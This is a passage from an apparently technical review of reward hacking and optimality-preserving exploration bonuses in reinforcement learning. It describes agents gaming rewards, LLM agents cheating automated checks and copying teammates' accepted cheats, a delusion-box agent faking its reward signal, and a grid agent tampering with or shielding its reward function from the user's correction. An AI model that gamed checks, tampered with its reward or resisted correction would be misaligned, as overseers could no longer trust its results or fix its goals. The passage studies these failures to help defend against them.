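If the agent can choose at random, the bonus is hackable again even at β = 0.05. An agent that goes straight to the exit with probability 0.9 and wanders otherwise has a task return of 0.82, better than the 0.80 for the detour. But its total is 0.895, against 0.90 for the detour, so the combined reward ranks the detour higher. Always going straight to the exit is still the best policy. A bonus can therefore be hackable without changing which policy is optimal, and this may not matter to a designer who cares only about the final policy.

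The theorem also implies that, when some policies are better than others at the task, adding a fixed bonus F makes R + βF unhackable over all stationary policies only if every policy's bonus return is a constant plus a fixed multiple of its task return. A potential-based reward meets this condition with a multiple of zero, since it adds the same amount to every policy's return. A bonus proportional to the task return would also meet it, but would be useless for exploration because it would be absent wherever the task reward was.

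Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that depend only on the state and action, but most exploration bonuses also depend on the agent's history. Their theorem still applies to a count or RND bonus frozen at one moment of training. If the combined reward ranks two policies wrongly at that moment, it may rank them correctly later, when the bonus has shrunk.

They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a proxy counts as hackable even if its only fault is giving a low return to some elaborate policy with a high true return. For example, a proxy for dishwashing would undervalue a policy that stops climate change, but this does no harm because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find such a policy. They suggest two less strict measures for future work, one that ignores small losses in true return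 and one that counts only policies the agent is likely to meet in training.

### One name for three problems

In the maze table, the task reward is correct and the bonus may measure novelty accurately, but their sum is highest for a policy that does worse at the task. The agents in Mountain Car and in the lever experiment had the same problem.

An agent can also earn the bonus without exploring. The noisy TV problem is one example, and *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) mentions a simpler one. A designer who wants a robot to explore rewards it for moving forward without hitting anything, and the robot finds that turning in circles is optimal. Here F is itself a proxy for exploration, and it can fail even if β is too small to affect the final policy. The agent might still do the task as well as it would have without the bonus, but the bonus would not have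 helped it learn.

In the boat race, the task reward was wrong because circling in the lagoon scored more than finishing the race. There was no bonus to remove, and adding an exploration bonus could have made matters worse by leading the agent to the lagoon sooner. An optimality-preserving bonus would not have fixed the problem, since circling would have remained the optimal policy.

A designer can separate these cases by experiment. Retraining with β = 0 removes both problems caused by the bonus but doesn't fix a faulty task reward. To find out whether the agent earns its bonus by exploring, the designer needs an independent measure of exploration, such as the share of distinct places the agent visits, without counting random pictures as places.

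### Rewards that depend on what the agent does to itself

Most bonuses change with the agent's experience, so the agent alters its own reward function at every step. The designer wants this, but it also lets the agent raise its reward by keeping old things unfamiliar instead of looking for new ones.

With an RND bonus, for example, the agent can keep the bonus for a difficult scene high by visiting it only rarely. If the bonus depends on visit counts, an agent that can edit its own memory could erase the counts and collect every first-visit bonus again. Ordinary training gives an agent little reason to learn to limit its visits, because discounting means that a bonus preserved for a thousand episodes adds almost nothing to the return it is trained to maximize, whereas erasing the counts would increase its reward immediately.

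Ring and Orseau study the extreme case with a thought experiment called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. As part of each action, the agent writes a small program, and the box runs it on the next observation before passing the result to the agent. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. The agents have unlimited computing power and consider every program that could be generating their observations.

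A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of each observation. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it believes with probability P that the box exists, and expects an average reward of r̄ per step if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P per step, and not using it is worth less than Pr̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore turns to the box at the latest when

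P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If r̄ is 0.5, the agent needs to be about two-thirds sure. The more it earns honestly, the surer it has to be, but for any r̄ below 1 some level of certainty is enough.

An agent with a goal would use the box to show itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would show itself something easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, would avoid constant use of the box. It learns nothing about the world from the output of a program it wrote itself, and that output replaces the observations it could learn from.

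Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. Their argument for the knowledge-seeking agent assumes the agent already knows the true environment, and they expect an agent that must learn the environment to behave similarly.

This only partly favors information-gain bonuses, because the 2011 model assumes that every environment is a deterministic program. Each coin toss therefore appears to rule out half of the remaining candidate programs, and a source of static would look like an endless supply of knowledge. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed an agent that does not count noise as information.

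An information-gain bonus would not stop an agent that also has a task reward from faking that reward. Ring and Orseau point out that the reinforcement learning agent can use the delusion box to replace its reward signal and let the rest of each observation through. An agent that maximises R + βF, where F is information gain, could therefore fake R and keep exploring the real world for F. It would lose only the information contained in the true reward.

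They also consider environments that can modify the agent's code, where the reinforcement learning agent can lose the code that operates the box. In a simplified version of this problem, it has the same best policy as an agent whose only aim is to survive. A survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. Once it gives enough weight to the possibility that an action will get its code deleted, it never tries that action again, even if the danger has passed.

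### Tampering with the function or with its input

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds of reward tampering. The agent can change the reward function, for instance by editing the program that computes it, or falsify the information that this program receives, as the delusion box does. They ask whether an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that it can tamper and would increase its reward by doing so.

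In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The intended values of θ are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with values that wrongly reward rocks. It gets the correct values if it walks past the user. It can also step on two special squares that switch the values between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises its reward sets both to +1 and collects everything.

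One remedy is to have the agent judge all future outcomes by its current reward function. It then gains nothing directly by changing the function. But if the agent expects that a changed function would change its behaviour, it has a reason to protect the current one. In the example, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If the agent instead plans as if its current reward function will always guide it, it has no reason to protect that function. It neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

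This remedy works badly for exploration bonuses. Suppose an agent has been on a square once and is considering staying there, with a count bonus of 1/√N and γ = 0.9. The next visit gives 0.71. If the agent estimates future bonuses from its present count, it expects 0.71 at every step, for a discounted total of 7.1. But the bonus shrinks with each visit, so the actual total is about 3.9. Ignoring changes to the reward function removes the incentive to tamper with the counts, but it also leads the agent to overrate whatever is currently new. Everitt and colleagues assume rewards that depend on the state and not on a changing reward function, and they leave the goals that arise from intrinsic rewards to future work.

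One proposed remedy for falsified input is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. In a second version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera. This raises a reward based on the camera image, but it doesn't raise one based on the agent's beliefs if the agent's predictive model is good enough to distinguish the pictures from diamonds. The remedy works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. Further training may also change how the model represents its beliefs, and so change the reward. An agent that takes this into account may have an incentive to keep its model as it is, even though the reward is meant to encourage learning.

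These results concern incentives under stated assumptions, and Everitt and colleagues leave building and testing practical algorithms to later work. Their analysis also excludes cases like the boat race, where an agent exploits a badly written reward without interfering with it. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They call the distinction between tampering and other reward hacking imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise any tampering whose effects show up in the state.

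### When hacking gets worse

Whether training finds a policy that exploits the proxy depends partly on the agent's ability. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) examined this with deliberately flawed proxies in simulated environments, including road traffic and a COVID epidemic. More capable agents, such as those with larger networks or more training, often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. Skalse and colleagues counted hacking in five of the nine settings. In some cases both rewards rose at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising.

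A designer who watched only the early part of such a run would have good reason to trust the proxy. The added reward in Mountain Car followed the same pattern, and count bonuses can too. While an agent is still learning its way through a maze, a higher bonus usually means that it has gone deeper. Once it can get out, it can often increase its bonus only by leaving the route to the exit.

Later work has concentrated on language models, whose reward often comes from a reward model, another network trained to score answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains why these scores become unreliable during training. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, so the reward model has seen almost none of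 them. As training changes the policy, its answers move further from the reward model's training examples, so the reward model has to extrapolate. An exploration bonus would probably make this worse, because it rewards unfamiliar answers, which the reward model is least able to judge.

A proxy can also break without further training if the agent gets new options. In Metoyer's (2026) experiment, a single exploitable action was enough to make an evolved reward worse than no added reward. Examples from other agents can have a similar effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Cheating meant getting past an automated check without properly doing the task. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated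 again on a new problem with no record of other agents' work, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

Vaid's experiments varied what the agents saw, not how strongly training had optimised a reward, so they don't test Goodhart's law. But they suggest that the same agent can be much more likely to exploit a proxy once it has an example to follow.

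Current agents cheat at widely different rates. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the rate at 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged over 25 scenarios, and the news site InternetUA (2026) gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same test. Such rates also depend on how testers define cheating and how many cases they catch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a run as cheating if the model goes beyond the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses another language model to find these cases and treats its results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some. The boat in the lagoon broke no rule of its game, so a test for rule-breaking could miss it.

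### Is it only a badly chosen coefficient?

One could object that "hacking" is too strong a word for an agent that chases its bonus, since the designer wrote both parts of R + βF, chose β, and can measure the task return separately. On this view, the agent has found no loophole and is doing what the formula rewards, so the designer should lower β. Amodei and colleagues consider the same objection to reward hacking in general, that each case is one designer's mistake and not a subject for research. They reply that the mistakes have common causes, such as goals that the agent can only partly observe, and that work on those causes could help with many tasks.

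The objection is partly right for exploration bonuses. In the maze table, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 restores the right order of the three policies, so it is fair to call the higher value a tuning error. The result at the higher value also fits the definition from Skalse and colleagues, which requires only that one return rises while the other falls, regardless of who is at fault. But the designer can choose a safe β from the table only because it lists the task returns. In a task hard enough to need a bonus, nobody knows those returns until some agent has succeeded, and a β small enough to be safe may be too small to get the agent to the exit.

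Tuning β doesn't help when the agent gets its bonus from static. A smaller β reduces the bonuses for static and for real discoveries by the same factor, so static remains just as attractive by comparison. The boat race had no β to lower. OpenAI's researchers could not have found the fault by measuring the task return, because that was the score the agent had learned to exploit.

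## Ways to keep the task's optimal policy while paying a bonus

A designer can't choose a safe β without knowing task returns that no agent has achieved yet. Several methods avoid this problem by changing how the agent receives the bonus. They aim to be optimality-preserving, meaning that the task's best policies stay the same whatever bonus the designer starts with. One method fades the bonus out, two subtract it again later, one changes it only where it would alter which action is best, and one replaces it with changes in a potential function.

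### Fading the bonus to zero

Behboudian and colleagues proposed Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES) in the same paper in which they exposed the flaw in the earlier scheme for arbitrary advice. The agent keeps two sets of action values. It learns Q_R from the task reward alone and Q_F from the added reward alone, and it chooses the action with the highest

Q_R(s, a) + ξQ_F(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 on a schedule the designer sets in advance. Suppose Q_R is 0.5 for the left door and 0.3 for the right door, while Q_F is 0 for the left and 0.4 for the right. The agent prefers the right door until ξ falls below 0.5, and the left door from then on.

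Bad advice can distort the experience this agent collects, but not the reward it uses to learn Q_R. In the experiments, PIES sped up learning when the advice was good, which the repaired version of the earlier scheme did not. It also reached the optimal policy when the advice was misleading.

The guarantee begins only when ξ reaches zero, and the agent then needs enough training to correct whatever the added reward taught it. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises the fixed schedule for ignoring how good the advice is, so the agent may waste time on bad advice and lose good advice too early. EIPO instead adjusts the weight according to the agent's results, but it has no comparable guarantee. Once the added reward has faded, the agent also has nothing to lead it into unexplored parts of the task.

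### Repaying the bonus at the end of the episode

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced a method that never removes the bonus. In Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), the agent receives its bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when it pays everything back. If the steps run from 0 to N − 1, the added reward on the last step is

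−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_(N−2)/γ).

Dividing each bonus by a power of γ compensates for the discounting of the later deduction. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent gets bonuses of 0.5 and 0.2 in the first two steps of a three-step episode. On the third step, 0.5/0.81 + 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.84 is subtracted from the agent's reward. The bonuses have a discounted sum of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the deduction has a discounted value of 0.81 × 0.84 ≈ 0.68, so they cancel.

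The cancellation also has to work from the middle of an episode, when the agent has received bonuses that have not yet been deducted. Each extra step multiplies the eventual deduction by 1/γ, but discounting multiplies its present value by γ, so the agent loses the same amount whatever it does next. Any further bonuses are cancelled by their own deductions. This is another form of the potential rule. If U_t is the bonus return still to come at step t, then F_t = U_t − γU_(t+1), so any stream of bonuses is already a change in the potential −U_t, and only the last step needs adjusting.

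The proof requires that a bonus never depend on the agent's later actions. Count-based bonuses, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and RND meet this condition, but most empowerment rewards don't, because the reward for a state depends partly on what the agent does afterwards.

PBIM's weakness is the size of the penalty it applies at the last step to cancel the earlier bonuses. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, this penalty includes the first bonus multiplied by 1/0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 23,000. A bonus of 0.01 on the first step alone would lead to a penalty of about 230, in a task whose only reward might be 1. If the agent received 0.01 at every step, the discounted sum of its bonuses would be only about 1, but the penalty would be about 23,000.

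| Steps in the episode | Multiplier for the first bonus, γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (a trained agent in DoorKey) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 640 (the time limit in DoorKey) | 615 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 150 |
| 4,500 (the limit used for *Montezuma's Revenge*) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10⁹ |

The repayment can also mislead the agent early in training. If every step brings a small gain and the last one a large loss, the agent first learns that places near the end of an episode are bad, including the exit of a maze. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus F̄ from each bonus so that gains and repayments both average about zero. Normalising doesn't reduce the multiplier, so in the 1,000-step episode a first bonus just 0.001 above average still adds about 23 to the repayment.

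### Repaying it after a delay

If a repayment after 1,000 steps is too large, the agent can repay sooner. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which Forbes and colleagues introduced later in 2024, lets the designer choose when the agent repays each bonus, and in what shares. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and no repayment may come before its bonus. In the simplest version, the agent repays every bonus after D steps:

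F′_t = F_t − F_(t−D)/γᴰ.

At the last step, GRM subtracts any bonuses it has not yet cancelled. A delay of zero cancels every bonus immediately, and a delay longer than the episode gives PBIM. With a delay of D = 10 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is only 1.11. Forbes and colleagues also prove that GRM covers every potential-based reward that meets their condition for preserving the optimal policies.

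With D = 1, the potential is the last bonus divided by γ. Suppose the plain bonus is 0.1 in a familiar area and 0.5 in an unfamiliar one, with γ = 0.99. Crossing into the unfamiliar area gives 0.5 − 0.1/0.99 = 0.399, and each further step there gives 0.5 − 0.5/0.99 = −0.005. The agent gains by reaching unfamiliar places and then loses a little for every step it stays. If the average bonus is subtracted, the agent instead gains a little by staying in low-bonus areas. These effects can't change the optimal policy, but the agent may need a long time to unlearn them.

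### The DoorKey results

Forbes and colleagues compared these versions on the small DoorKey map, in the same three settings used for the plain bonus. The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training. The numbers in brackets are how many million training steps the agent needed to reach that level.

| Added reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
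|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 (2.95) | not learned | not learned |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 (1.46) | 60.5 (2.88) | 62.0 (6.07) |
| PBIM | 37.1 (2.29) | not learned | not learned |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 (1.67) | 51.8 (1.67) | 51.2 (1.26) |
| GRM, D = 10 | 37.4 (1.01) | 37.6 (1.17) | 37.6 (1.18) |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 36.8 (1.85) | 37.1 (1.50) | 38.0 (1.19) |
| GRM, D = 1 | 36.2 (5.39) | not learned | 35.7 (5.86) |
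| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.9 (8.71) | 36.3 (2.62) | 37.5 (1.67) |

In the two harder settings, agents with the plain bonus took 60 steps. The best corrected versions reduced this to about 36, which matches an agent without a bonus in the easy setting. A delay of ten steps gave the most consistent results and usually the fastest learning. Normalised PBIM ended at about 51 steps. It has the same optimal policy as the task, so its 15 extra steps come from unfinished learning.

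The study seems to rest on one training run per table entry. Forbes and colleagues report no repeated runs. They mention 16 processes running at once and report the spread among them, but parallel processes of this kind usually collect experience for one shared agent. The figures for no bonus, the plain bonus and both PBIM versions match those in the first PBIM paper to the last digit, so they are not a replication. The significance tests compare measurements from the end of training, so they can show that these particular agents differ, but not that retraining would produce the same ranking.

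GRM with D = 1 failed at α = 0.02 but gave the shortest episodes in the table at α = 0.025, which suggests that chance played a part. Forbes and colleagues suggest that a larger α gives a clearer signal, but an unlucky run would explain the failure just as well. A single run marked "not learned" is weak evidence, since Villalobos-Arias and colleagues had two of ten runs without a bonus fail on a DoorKey map of the same size. The difference between 60 and 36 steps is more trustworthy, because it appears in both harder settings and fits the calculation that wandering increases the total reward there.

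The cliff experiments do have ten runs per method. On the short cliff, where the plain RND agent had settled on a longer route, both D = 1 versions consistently took the best route. The two papers report contradictory results for a second cliff, 50 squares long. In the first paper, no agent settled on a stable route, and the average return during training stayed below −100. In the second, with the same listed settings, all the agents came within about a step of the best route, even the one without a bonus. The second paper doesn't explain the change, so the long-cliff results provide little evidence about either method.

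### Correcting only what would change the best action

PBIM and GRM make the agent's total bonus independent of its actions, which is more than is needed to preserve the optimal policy. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward would double every return and leave the optimal policy unchanged, but GRM would still cancel it. Forbes and colleagues (2025) set out two weaker conditions. Every action that is optimal for the task must remain optimal with the bonus, and every other action must remain suboptimal.

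Their method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes the bonus only as far as these conditions demand. It needs separate critics for the two rewards. V_E is the task return that the agent expects from its current state under its current policy, and Q_E is the task return it expects if it takes a particular action first. V_I is the expected bonus return, and V_I(s′) is the same quantity in the next state. ADOPS first calculates

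Ω = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + F + γV_I(s′)),

which is the total value of the current policy minus the total value of the action. It then adds a correction F₂ to the bonus:

- if Q_E < V_E, F₂ is the smaller of 0 and Ω − ε;
- if Q_E ≥ V_E, F₂ is the larger of 0 and Ω.

Here ε is a tiny positive number. The first rule lowers the bonus for an action that is worse for the task but looks attractive because of its bonus. The second rule raises the bonus for an action that is at least as good for the task but looks unattractive.

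Suppose V_E = 1, Q_E = 0.9, V_I = 2, γV_I(s′) = 2 and F = 0.5. The action lowers task return by 0.1, but its total value is 0.9 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.4, compared with 3 for the current policy, so an agent that maximised the total would choose it. Ω is 3 − 3.4 = −0.4, so the correction is −0.4 − ε and the bonus falls from 0.5 to 0.1 − ε. The action's total value is now 0.9 + 0.1 − ε + 2 = 3 − ε, just below the current policy's value.

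For the opposite case, suppose another action has Q_E = 1.1, no bonus of its own and γV_I(s′) = 1.5. It is better for the task, but its total value is only 2.6. ADOPS adds 0.4, which raises the total to 3, the same as the current policy's.

ADOPS doesn't require episodes to end, and the bonus may depend on later actions, so in principle it works with empowerment. But it compares each action with the current policy rather than with the best action. Suppose V_E is 1, one action has a Q_E of 1.1 and a large bonus, and another has a Q_E of 1.5 and no bonus. ADOPS doesn't change the first action's bonus, so the agent may move to that action first. When the agent later tries the second action occasionally, V_E rises above 1.1, and the first rule pushes the 1.1 action below the policy's value.

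The proof therefore assumes that training ends only at a "stable" policy, one for which no single change of action would be preferable in this way. That is reasonable for an agent that keeps exploring, but the agent may have to detect a difference hardly larger than ε, which Forbes and colleagues set to 0.0000001. Errors in the critics' estimates could easily hide a difference that small.

The method also weakens the bonus early in training, just when the agent needs it. Before the agent has found any task reward, accurate critics would give V_E = Q_E = 0 for every action, so the second rule applies everywhere and raises the reward of any action that brings less bonus than average. Untrained critics are also inaccurate. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested ADOPES, which starts with the plain bonus and phases in the correction during training, so its guarantee applies only at the end.

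### Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues tested all these methods on *Montezuma's Revenge* with an RND bonus. Earlier RND agents had capped each task reward at 1, but Forbes and colleagues dropped the cap because it makes a reward of 2,000 count the same as one of 1,000 and can itself change the optimal policy.

| Method | Runs | Task return compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM, both versions | 1 each | None earned |
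| GRM with D = 1 | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| GRM with D = 1, normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| PIES | 20 | Lower, not quite significantly (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher on average |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |
| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | Higher on average |

The PBIM agents almost immediately settled on standing still. Forbes and colleagues checked the rewards and found repayments of around 10¹⁹, the size the formula predicts for long episodes. A single run per version is enough here, since the arithmetic explains the failure. For GRM, they first tried a wide range of delays in single runs and found that shorter ones did better. Even the best delay, one step, did worse than plain RND.

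This version of PIES faded the bonus in the reward itself, whereas Behboudian and colleagues had faded its influence on the choice of action. The bonus reached zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered. In the second half it learned from the task reward alone, which was the correct objective, but it performed worse than it had when the bonus distorted that objective.

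PIES may have done well early because its bonus was shrinking. RND's usual coefficient is 1, and a lower one may suit this game better. ADOPES with half the bonus learned faster than any other method, which supports this explanation. The study has no plain RND agent with half the bonus, so it can't separate the effects of the coefficient and the correction.

The evidence that ADOPES beats RND is modest. Forbes and colleagues compared three versions of ADOPES with RND, and a cautious significance threshold for three comparisons is a p-value of about 0.017. The advantage over PIES is much clearer, with p-values below 0.0001 for all three versions. These results all come from one game, and Taïga and colleagues found that the benefits of a bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* mostly didn't carry over to other Atari games.

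### Paying for change in a potential over the whole history

The methods so far begin with an existing bonus and correct it. Lidayan and colleagues have the designer write a potential, as in the 1999 theorem, but let it depend on everything the agent has experienced in training. If h_t is that history at step t, the reward is

F = γΦ(h_t) − Φ(h_(t−1)).

A BAMDP potential-based shaping function (BAMPF) is named after the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the agent's knowledge is part of the state. Its potential, Φ, can measure how much the agent has learned, for example by counting the different places it has visited.

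In meta-learning, an outer algorithm searches for a good learning algorithm. If the bonus is the change in a potential Φ, the bonuses over a learner's whole lifetime telescope to −Φ(h₀). This total is the same for every learner, so the bonus doesn't change which one is best. Lidayan and colleagues also prove that any added reward without this form will mislead the search in some environment.

Lidayan and colleagues tested this on a bandit problem with two arms whose odds were unknown to the learner. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and each learner had ten pulls to find and use the better one. Without a bonus, the outer algorithm at first produced learners that switched arms too much. The researchers therefore set the potential to the number of times a learner had pulled whichever arm rewarded it first. The outer algorithm still found the optimal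 strategy, and did so faster.

When the same number was added directly as a reward, the search settled on learners that stuck with the first winner whatever happened next. If a learner picks its first arm at random and that arm gives a reward, there is still a one in ten chance that it is the worse arm. These results are averages over ten runs.

The other guarantee covers ordinary learning and requires that Φ never fall and have an upper limit, as the count of levers tried does. The agent's actions in an episode affect its added return only through the final potential. Once the agent has tried 99 of the 100 levers, no policy can raise Φ by more than 1, and once it has tried them all, every policy ends with the same potential.

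Both conditions are necessary for this argument. If Φ counted the different images an agent had seen, a source of static would keep raising it forever. If Φ measured the variety in the agent's last ten actions, it could fall and rise again, so the agent could gain in every episode by varying its actions more towards the end.

### Mountain Car and the noisy television

In Mountain Car, a reward for the car's distance from the lowest point taught the agent to avoid the flag. Lidayan and colleagues compared this reward with two potential-based versions, again over ten runs. The first used the car's current distance as the potential. This preserved the optimal policy but didn't help the agent learn, possibly because the car has to roll back and forth to gain speed. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of ten times the distance, the bonus for climbing from 0.3 to 0.4 is 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96, and the bonus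 for rolling back is 0.99 × 3 − 4 = −1.03.

The second version used the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training. Setting a new record of 0.4 after one of 0.3 still gives 0.96, but rolling back now gives only 0.99 × 4 − 4 = −0.04. In the experiment, the potential moved only halfway towards a new record at each step, because the car sometimes set a record by luck before it could reach that distance reliably. The agent explored further early in training, learned to reach the flag sooner than with the other rewards, and didn't start avoiding it later. Unlike the plain distance reward, which was safe only at some scales, this one is safe at any scale.

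Prediction error doesn't meet the conditions directly because it rises whenever the agent turns to something random. Lidayan and colleagues split it into two parts for their eight-state environment with a television. One is an ordinary potential on states, equal to the error of a predictor that doesn't change within an episode. The other is the best accuracy the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions, which watching television can't keep increasing. In 20 runs, agents given the converted reward found the task reward sooner than agents with no added reward, and they didn't get stuck at the television.

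This supports the guarantee more than the usefulness of the method. The researchers wrote the fixed predictor by hand, with an error of 0 in the first state, 1 in the next three and 3 in the last four. The task reward was in the last state, so this potential already guided the agent toward it.

### Does information lose its value when the episode ends?

Lidayan and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't have to repay a bonus for information at the end of each episode, because what it has learned stays useful afterwards. In a maze that never changes, an agent that finds a new corridor in one episode can use it in later episodes. Under PBIM, however, the agent gets the same total bonus for the episode in which it found the corridor as for one in which it stood still. In Mountain Car, by contrast, a record carries over to the next episode, so the agent keeps the bonus for setting it.

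The objection concerns the incentive to explore, since the agent keeps what it has learned in its networks either way. Avoiding cancellation also has a drawback, because PBIM's cancellation protects the optimal policy from the first episode, while a bounded potential over the history protects it only once the potential has nearly stopped rising. Nobody knows in advance when that will be, and in a large environment training may end first. Cancelling can also be the right choice. In the bandit problem, Lidayan and colleagues themselves set the potential to zero after the tenth pull, because the learner then had no further use for its information.

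### Which policies each method protects

A classic potential shifts the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so it keeps the whole ranking of policies. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this holds no matter how inaccurate the potential is, as long as it is zero in terminal states. PBIM and GRM also keep the whole ranking, because the discounted bonuses and repayments in each episode add up to zero.

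ADOPS keeps the optimal policy ranked first but may change the order of the others. The plain bonus at β = 0.2 reversed the order of the three maze policies, whose task returns are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10. The table treats each policy as a single choice at the start, and its last column uses the ideal form of ADOPS, which replaces the current policy's values with the optimal policy's.

| Policy | Task return | With the plain bonus | With PBIM or GRM | With ideal ADOPS |
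|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the exit | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Looks into side rooms, then exits | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.10 − ε |
| Wanders and rarely exits | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 − ε |

ADOPS ranks the task's optimal policy first, but only by a margin of ε. An agent that comes within 0.001 of the best total could be following any of the three policies, including the one that hardly ever finds the exit. With PBIM or GRM, an agent that close to the best total is equally close to the best task return. ADOPS can also leave two inferior policies in the wrong order if both already rank below the best one, so its reward can still be hackable. Since trained agents rarely reach the exact optimum, the order of the inferior policies often matters more than which policy ranks first.

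The guarantees also start at different times:

| Method | What it protects | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Potential on states | The ranking of all policies | The start |
| PBIM and GRM | The ranking of all policies | The start |
| PIES | The ranking of all policies | When the weight reaches zero |
| ADOPS | The optimal policies | When training has converged |
| Bounded, never-falling potential over the history | The best policy, to within a small margin | When the potential has nearly stopped rising |

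### Why a protected policy may still be out of reach

All these results concern which policy is best under the combined reward, and none guarantees that the agent will find it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the PBIM agents never moved, even though their combined reward kept the task's optimal policy.

When a later penalty cancels the bonus, the guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved conflicts with the bonus's benefit to exploration. If a critic predicted every penalty correctly from the start, the bonus would not affect the agent's choice between actions, and the agent would explore no better than without one. The bonus helps only until the critic learns to predict the penalty. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the late penalty an advantage of PBIM because it makes the cancellation hard for the agent to discover. A longer delay preserves the critic's useful mistake for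 longer but also increases the multiplier on the penalty, which may be why a delay of ten steps worked well in DoorKey and even one step was too long in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

ADOPS, by contrast, needs the critics to be accurate. If the agent wrongly estimates that the exit route is worse than its current one, ADOPS cuts the bonus for the exit route whenever that bonus would make the route look attractive, which helps the mistake persist.

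Common engineering steps can also break the cancellation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lists replay buffers, critics that learn from their own estimates, and reward normalisation among the conditions under which a guarantee must still hold. For instance, many agents normalise rewards by dividing them by a running estimate of their spread. If that estimate doubles between a bonus and the later penalty meant to cancel it, the penalty cancels only half the bonus. Capping PBIM's enormous final penalty at −1 to stabilise training would remove almost all of that penalty, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

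*TACO* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools, defines its reward as a change in potential. However, it rescales rewards within groups of attempts and only estimates the values on which the potential depends. The paper therefore describes its use of the theorem as "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

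## Bonuses based on a language model's judgement

An optimality-preserving method controls how the agent receives a bonus, but the designer still has to decide which experiences to reward. Novelty is a crude criterion, because a count or RND bonus can be as large for an unfamiliar stretch of wall as for an unfamiliar key. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, imagine a robot facing a desk. The robot could explore by hitting the desk at different speeds, each of them new, while a person would go straight for the drawer and the objects on top. They call discovering what is interesting a chicken-and-egg problem, because the agent can't know that something is interesting until it has tried it and seen an interesting result.

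People overcome this by using what they already know. For example, the players in Dubey and colleagues' study picked up the key before going to the door. Language models learn from text written by people with such knowledge, so some designers now base the bonus on a language model's judgement.

### How Motif turns opinions into a reward

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, tested bonuses based on a language model's judgement in NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels and hundreds of monster types. Novelty bonuses do badly there. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, explain that such bonuses can work in small environments but fail in those too large to explore fully.

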